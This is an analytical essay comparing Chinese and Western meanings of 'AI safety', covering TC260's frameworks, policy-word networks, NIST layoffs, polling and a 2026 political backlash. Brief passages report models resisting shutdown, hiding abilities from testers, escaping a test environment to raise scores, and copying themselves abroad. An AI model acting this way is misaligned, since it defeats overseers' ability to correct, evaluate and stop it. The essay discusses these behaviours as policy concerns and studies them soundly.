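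In Framework 2.0, TC260 also raised the concern that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). One of its suggestions was to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. To guard against losing control of AI systems, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and a way to shut a system down with one click.

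TC260 released the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for research on shared principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks". It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores, all problems that Western alignment researchers study.

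The same chapter shows how much *anquan* can cover. Its first category, which TC260 translates as "inherent safety risks", includes:

- models that deceive their testers
- algorithms that discriminate
- training data that interferes with the alignment of a model's values and leads to illegal outputs
- foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips

TC260 treats losing access to chips as a threat to *anquan*. This would surprise most people in Western AI safety, many of whom see American controls on chip exports as a possible safety measure.

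Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that Framework 3.0 isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. China's detailed tests for chatbots mostly cover content, while its fullest discussion of catastrophe is in advisory documents, so China separates political content from catastrophe to some extent.

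### Are China and the West converging?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments, one of which was to test their models. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe. His colleague Matt Sheehan argued that the vague Chinese term for "AI safety" had begun to cover international concerns such as existential risk.

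Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, disagreed in an article published before the chatbot standard took effect. He pointed out that 10 of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had helped write the standard. It had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so they knew about it when they signed. He concluded that "AI safety and security" in the pledge probably meant what it means in the standard, where the party's political security comes first.

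Colville drew on a set of sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly written by an organisation that was important in drafting it. In these questions, advocacy of human rights is classed as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Even academic research and public art can be classed as terrorism or extremism.

He then asked three Chinese models, in English, whether they could recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in western China, and the sample questions treat efforts to preserve their culture as a threat to national unity. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named no programmes and said the government was working hard to protect the cultures of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but also promoted government initiatives. Asked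 about Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that there was "no such thing as a 'democratization process'" there.

This is a very small test. Colville reports one question to all three models and one more answer from Zhipu's, and doesn't say whether he repeated the tests. He reached DeepSeek's model through another company's service, and he didn't ask a Western model the same question. The replies also can't show whether the standard caused the censorship, since it wasn't yet in force, though companies could have been preparing for it. Still, the answers are so close to official language that chance is unlikely to explain them.

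More importantly, the test doesn't measure concern about catastrophe. A Chinese company can censor answers about Taiwan and also try to stop its model from helping terrorists, just as an American company can moderate content and also test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Neither helping to write the standard nor signing a pledge proves whether a company was sincere about the pledge.

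The two sides agree on more than this dispute suggests. Colville thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer, writing after his article, say control of politically sensitive content has mainly driven China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect this to change. The two sides differ mostly on how seriously to take the advisory documents.

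Sheehan and Singer think Chinese advice tends to become binding rules faster than American advice does. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention are about labelling AI-generated content, which is closer to content control than to preventing catastrophes.

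The best evidence for their view came later, in May 2026, when the CAC and other Chinese authorities issued guidelines for AI agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and that they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. This shows that the concern has spread beyond the frameworks, although the phrase could also describe an agent that deletes the wrong files, which is far from a machine competing with humanity for power.

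Colville makes another argument that doesn't depend on what the companies meant. Some people who study catastrophic risk say the risks include authoritarian governments using AI to control information and shape public opinion. If they are right, some of what the Chinese government does in the name of safety is itself a catastrophic risk.

### A network of policy words

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (January 2026), Guo and Zhang tried to measure what "safety" means in policy documents. They collected 2023–2025 texts from the European Union, the United States and China and built a network of words for each, linking words that often appeared within 15 words of each other.

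They then calculated how closely pairs of words were associated by comparing how often two words appeared together with how often they would do so by chance. A score of 0 means the words appeared together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appeared together. They also counted each word's links to other words and identified which words had the best-connected neighbours.

| | European Union | United States | China |
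|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the most links | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan* (0.286) |
| Word with the best-connected neighbours | "Conformity assessment" (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generated content" (0.484) |
| Word most closely associated with "safety" or *anquan* | "Health" (0.517) | "Robustness" (0.383) | "Stability" (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. In their view, Europe treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States treats it as a system that should work reliably, and China treats it as a possible source of disorder. They say that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous" with maintaining social order.

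The numbers don't support a claim that strong. *Anquan* appears in 2,294 of the 15-word windows, and only 128 of those (less than 6%) also contain "stability". In the European windows that contain "safety", 44% also contain "health".

The samples may also be tiny. If the window moves along one word at a time, a single mention of a word falls into 15 windows. "Stability" appears in 135 windows altogether, which suggests about nine mentions. "Robustness" appears in 15 of the American windows, so that result could come from a single sentence.

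The central position of *anquan* is also partly due to the language. In English, the links are divided between separate entries for "safety" and "security", whereas in Chinese they all go to *anquan*. "Stability" also does not always have a political meaning. For example, the chatbot standard's section on keeping a service stable is about backups.

The finding about content is more convincing. In the Chinese texts, the best-connected words are about generated content and how to label it. This is consistent with both the chatbot standard and Sheehan and Singer's account of the binding rules. Guo and Zhang warn that policy documents don't show how officials enforce them.

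### The minister's list and the "super intelligence" dialogue

In September 2026 two Chinese lists of AI risks came out a day apart. The first was by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose article appeared in the CAC's own magazine on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen named six main risks. In order, they were:

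1. Political rumours and harmful information spread by "hostile forces".
2. Cyberattacks made easier by models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.
3. Foreign spying and leaks of data.
4. Other countries' restrictions on technology.
5. Damage to social governance.
6. Changes in warfare.

Chen called the first risk a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Bias comes under the fifth risk. A Chinese summary, 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), reports Chen's warning that opaque algorithms and poisoned data could amplify social prejudices. The six risks don't include AI escaping human control.

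The next day TC260 published Framework 3.0, which discusses loss of control at length. A reader could conclude from Chen's article alone that *anquan* means protecting the regime, or from the framework alone that China shares the worries of Western alignment researchers. Chen's list may reflect his job as the minister responsible for catching spies, and his silence on loss of control doesn't mean that the whole government ignores it.

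In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch its "intrinsic and derivative risks". The second phrase is hard to understand without TC260's framework, which uses the same categories. Its "derivative" risks are effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. TC260's English version calls them "secondary" risks in one chapter heading and "derivative" risks in another.

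The United States brought its own vague term to the talks that followed in September. Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, and the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the talks to machines that surpass people. If the Chinese negotiators call the subject *anquan*, that doesn't narrow it much either. The talks could be about runaway AI, cyberattacks or political rumours, and both sides would need to say which.

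"Human control" is more specific, but it leaves open which humans have control. Sheehan and Singer write that one of the party's fears is AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". For a government that wants to control both information and technology, a chatbot that criticises the party and a system that ignores its operators are both failures of control, though the second is far more dangerous.

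Confidence in that control may also make extinction seem less likely. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article by Lily Kuo carried by The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing could simply pull the plug on a rogue AI, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. These measures would do little against a system that had already copied itself abroad.

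### One regulator, and a proposal for a second word

The English term "AI safety" broadened over several years as companies and governments applied a researchers' term to new kinds of work. Chinese officials already used *anquan* broadly, including in the names of laws on cybersecurity and data. They also gave most of the work on AI *anquan* to one regulator, the CAC, which oversees the filing of chatbots and guides the frameworks on catastrophic risk. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, prepares documents on both.

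In China, a published standard lists political rules first, whereas critics who say that "AI safety" in America is a cover for political speech rules have to show a hidden motive.

Some Chinese researchers also find the word too broad. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "Not all *anquan* is the same"), proposes that computer scientists keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. *Anbao* already means protective security, as in arrangements to guard embassy staff. Zhao, of Wuhan University, opens the paper with the renaming of the British institute.

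Zhao distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means that a system doesn't harm its surroundings, and security means that threats in its surroundings don't harm the system. The two can affect each other. Suppose engineers argue that a self-driving car is safe because they have dealt with every hazard they identified. Their argument would fail if an attacker got past the checks on software updates and changed how the car detects obstacles. Reviewers who call both problems *anquan* may recheck the list of hazards without considering an attacker.

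Zhao expects people to object that the old usage is too well established, and so doesn't ask anyone to rename laws or existing standards. Authors would keep the official names and add the new term when they first mention a subject. Whether *anbao* spreads or people drop it will depend on how useful it proves.

The proposal could help engineers, but it wouldn't separate political content from catastrophe. Zhao doesn't discuss content control, and applying the distinction to it puts some of each subject under both words:

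| | *Anquan* (safety) | *Anbao* (security) |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | A chatbot repeats a forbidden claim from its training data | A hostile group uses a chatbot to spread political rumours |
| Catastrophe | A system pursues the wrong goal and escapes control | A terrorist gets past a model's filters to make a pathogen |

The forbidden claim fits under *anquan* only if it counts as a harm, and whether it does is a political question that English speakers argue about too. *Anbao* might even suit the party's purposes, since Zhao includes "social order" among the things that security work protects.

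Chinese already has a better term for separating political censorship from catastrophic risk, "content security". An official who wanted to discuss only catastrophic risk could leave content security off the agenda.

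## What the confusion cost

American and Chinese negotiators who discuss *anquan* or "super intelligence" may lose time finding out which risk the other side means. People have blamed the English term "AI safety" for larger losses: government staff, public trust, good relations among researchers, and effort that might have gone into preventing catastrophes.

It is fair to blame the confusion for a loss only if different names for content moderation, bias mitigation and catastrophic-risk research would probably have prevented it. A government can cut jobs or decide not to regulate AI companies even when it understands how the three differ.

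### The threat to the American institute

On 19 February 2025, news broke that NIST, which housed what was then the US AI Safety Institute, was preparing to fire its probationary employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted". Bloomberg's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that up to about 500 people across NIST could be fired. Some had already received verbal notice, though officials hadn't settled the final scope.

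The timing made this look like an attack on AI safety. The week before, Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris to which the institute's staff were not invited. A former Commerce Department official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word might do no harm in the short term, but knowing less about the most powerful models would be dangerous later. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later proposed making the institute permanent, was already planning a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. If Republicans disliked the word "safety" partly because of "woke" chatbots, the confusion may have made the institute easier to threaten.

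General job cuts better explain the threat to the institute. New federal employees are typically on probation for a year, and the administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it dated from late 2023. Axios left open whether the administration objected to the institute's work or was just firing the people who were easiest to fire.

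NIST's semiconductor programme, CHIPS for America, is a useful comparison. It pays companies to make computer chips in the United States, which has nothing to do with chatbots refusing to tell jokes or with the word "safety". But it was also a new Biden-era programme with many recent hires, and it expected to lose more than half its staff.

The semiconductor programme lost the most staff in the firings on 3 March. Axios (2025) reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees, of whom 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same total and quotes an employee who said that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone. Neither report mentions anyone from the AI institute.

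Critics of a plan to dismiss as many as 500 people had warned of severe damage. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) argued that the layoffs would probably delay Trump's own plans for AI. The March firings came to about a seventh of the 500 dismissals the critics had feared.

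The administration's dislike of regulation probably mattered too. Officials who want fewer rules for AI companies have reason to be wary of an institute that looks for dangers in those companies' products, whatever its name. But not all of them were wary. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted "light-touch" AI standards like those NIST had developed for cybersecurity.

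The institute was under threat, but these reports don't show that it lost any technical staff because of confusion over its name. Both institutes did lose their research on bias. In Britain, at least, that loss came from a decision about priorities rather than from confusing the subjects, since Kyle said openly which work he was dropping.

### Public trust

Yitz and Christiano both feared that irritating chatbots would turn people against work on extinction risk, but neither measured whether this was happening. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that most Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. If chatbots had turned people against this work on a large scale, few Americans would take the danger seriously by now.

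The word "safety" doesn't seem to put people off either. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet "independent safety standards" even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In addition, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so people can evidently distrust the companies that write the rules for chatbots and still want them to meet safety standards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released a day earlier, found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI.

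Those respondents may have had very different "safety standards" in mind, such as rules on bioweapons, fraud or what a chatbot tells a child. When Quinnipiac asked, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

Any damage from the association with "woke AI" should be greatest among Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a Chicago research centre. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five other surveys, including one by the Pew Research Center, and finds that negative views of AI outnumber positive ones in all five. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also compares the parties.

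| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June 2026) | 56% | 49% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% |

Republicans are less worried on all three measures, but the parties gave similar answers to the question closest to loss of control. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

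Changes over time tell us more than a single poll. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. Now 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are. YouGov recruits its panel from volunteers, which Roser avoids because it can produce badly biased results, but the 19-point rise among liberals is too large to ignore.

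Conservatives therefore kept worrying about extinction during the years of Gemini's pictures and the order against "woke AI", but unlike liberals, they didn't become more worried. Perhaps more of them would have if "AI safety" had never become associated with speech rules.

Party loyalty is a simpler explanation. Many voters take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, and the Trump administration has favoured fast AI development since early 2025. Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September 2026, days before the AP-NORC survey and YouGov's survey on serious risks. The gap between the parties was smallest in Pew's June survey, although Pew also asked a different question.

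None of these figures measures what people think "AI safety" means, or whether the name affects their views. Researchers could find out by describing the same law on testing AI models to two randomly chosen groups, calling it an "AI safety" law for one group and a law to prevent AI catastrophes for the other. If conservatives liked it less under the first name, the label would be reducing their support. Without such a result, the claim that the confusion reduced public support for researchers is a guess, and the polls suggest that any loss was fairly small.

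### Quarrels among researchers

Fearnley and Habli think the wider meaning of "AI safety" causes conflict among researchers, and they describe two complaints. One is that including injustice makes the field far too broad, since a safety assessment would have to deal with almost anything undesirable. The other comes from people who work on safe and responsible AI but don't want to be part of movements such as effective altruism and longtermism, which many people associate with existential risk. For example, an engineer who makes medical software more reliable might avoid the term "AI safety" because it could suggest that they believe superintelligence is coming.

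The evidence is mostly published comments, including Tasioulas's and Albergotti's, which show that some people were annoyed, but not how many or whether it changed anyone's work. Indifference may be more common than conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared safety and ethics papers in 2026 and classed nearly all of them as disengaged from the other field. Crawford was already attacking the worry about superintelligence in 2016, when the two fields still had different names.

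Fearnley and Habli claim only that the wider meaning "contributed" to a "somewhat fractious atmosphere". This is plausible, because people working under the same name can argue about which risks it covers, who decides, and whose methods carry authority. The answers can affect funding, regulation and which experts a government consults. But researchers also compete for money and influence when their fields have separate names. The confusion probably made an old quarrel somewhat worse, though nobody quoted here has measured how much.

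Fearnley and Habli also suggest that separate fields make it easier to say who should prevent a particular harm, and who was responsible if it happens anyway. If a company's safety staff and its ethics staff could both be responsible for a biased hiring program, each may assume the other has checked it. They don't give an example of the name causing this.

### Effort spent on speech rules

The confusion may also lead companies to put effort into rules the public can see and neglect more dangerous problems. Any user can notice when a chatbot refuses to write a slur, but few will ever hear about a test for deception. A company that wants credit for "safety" may therefore prefer to work on refusals. Many safety benchmarks also have far more questions about refusals than about long tasks.

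Test questions take little work to write, however, and counting them doesn't show how a company divides its staff or money. Finding that out would require several years of budgets or staff numbers for content moderation and catastrophic-risk research, ideally from before and after the company began calling both "safety".

Even those figures wouldn't be enough to show what the confusion cost, because a company whose chatbot gains millions of users has to hire more moderators whatever it calls their work. Their pay would be a cost of the confusion only if the company would otherwise have spent the money on preventing catastrophes.

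Without budgets or staff numbers, the idea that speech rules took resources from catastrophic-risk research is only a suspicion. The cuts that Lazar and Nelson complained about in 2023 are some evidence against it, because they were to trust-and-safety teams, not to safety research. But that was a report about a few companies in one year, so it can't settle the matter.

### What the shared name may have helped

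The shared name could also have had benefits, but claims about them need as much evidence as claims about the costs. The main benefit Fearnley and Habli describe is better risk management, because risk managers with a narrow idea of safety may check data quality and model design but overlook how people will use the model.

A broader idea of AI safety encourages teams to consider more kinds of harm and how they interact. For example, a team that considers vaccine researchers as well as attackers can better decide how strict a biology filter should be. Fearnley and Habli cite a growing literature that covers many kinds of risk, but they don't measure whether any AI system became safer as a result.

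Shared methods are the clearest benefit of doing both kinds of work together. Alignment researchers developed the method of comparing paired answers that companies now use to train refusals. Commercial demand for well-behaved chatbots probably also brought alignment researchers more money, colleagues and real systems to study. Most of these benefits depended on the technology rather than the shared name, since the training method would have worked equally well if companies had called refusals "content policy".

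A broad term may hold a political coalition together better than a narrow one, because people outside the field don't sort their worries the way researchers do. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks but also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everyone. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, wanted to protect children, teenagers and privacy.

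A politician who promised "AI safety" might appeal to both of them, but promising "existential safety" might lose Stewart. Two interviews are only an illustration, though, and a coalition can use another name, as when Bannon and Sanders appeared together in Washington at a "Pro-Human Assembly".

### The backlash of September 2026

The public argument over AI in September 2026 is a good test of whether the old confusion still does harm, because it was clearly about extinction rather than offensive jokes from the start. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned over fears that the company's technology could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed that there was a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade.

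Some critics called people who warn about AI woke. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking such people. He sorted the attacks into nine types, one of which linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others called effective altruism a "doomer cult", criticised METR (an independent organisation that tests AI models), or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Each type became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation.

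The best-known opponents of a slowdown mostly talked about hoaxes, cartels and China in those weeks. Johnston's collection shows that the accusation of wokeness was still circulating, even though the proposals contained no rules about political speech. This is some evidence that the association with content moderation has outlasted the disputes that produced it.

But Johnston also found a strong rival explanation for the criticism. Much of it came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working on the industry's behalf. He names the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Andreessen's venture capital firm, which funds some of this advocacy. An investor who expects to lose money from regulation has a reason to oppose it whatever it is called. Someone who wants to call effective altruists a cult can also do so just as easily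 if effective altruists describe their work as "existential safety".

Johnston sides with the people giving the warnings and attributes "less-than-pure motivations" to the industry figures who oppose them, though he concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism. Because he searched for accounts that were spreading these attacks, he can't show how common such views were among everyone who discussed AI. People with similar interests may also post similar things without coordinating, and some may believe what they write. Johnston found heavy posting by critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think the warnings are hype.

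It is also unclear whether the attacks worked. Johnston thinks they did in many ways, and he points out that the White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But the administration had opposed strict AI regulation long before September, so it may have already agreed with the critics rather than been persuaded by them. In the AP-NORC survey, which began 16 days after Coxon resigned, most Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. The attacks may have had more influence on politicians than on the public.

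Krueger has similar doubts about the longer campaign against the label. He thinks the Trump administration and technology companies have used its association with "wokeness" to dismiss common fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. In his view, early safety work on language models made this easier by paying so much attention to racial and gender bias. But he isn't sure how successful they have been, and he doesn't think the confusion has done too much damage to the discussion of AI safety.

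Other critics objected to the substance of the warnings. In an article published on 22 September in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that the "AI safety" movement, by which he means the people who fear superintelligence, is making AI less safe. He says they want to keep the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about AI and less able to defend itself against harmful uses.

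To show what the movement wants, Petti describes *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known people in AI safety. In the happier one, the American government forces all the AI laboratories to consolidate under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. Petti reasonably finds this sinister, but writing a scenario doesn't necessarily mean recommending everything in it. He also questions whether AI will surpass people at every kind of task, and whether superior intelligence would be enough to overcome human resistance. A clearer name for the research wouldn't answer those questions, because they are about the danger itself.

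His worry about secrecy is harder to dismiss, although some safety proposals would make AI companies more open. Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development, for instance, include independent audits and having outside evaluators work within the companies. CAISI has become more secretive, but reportedly as part of a national security push by an administration that plays down the danger of superintelligence.
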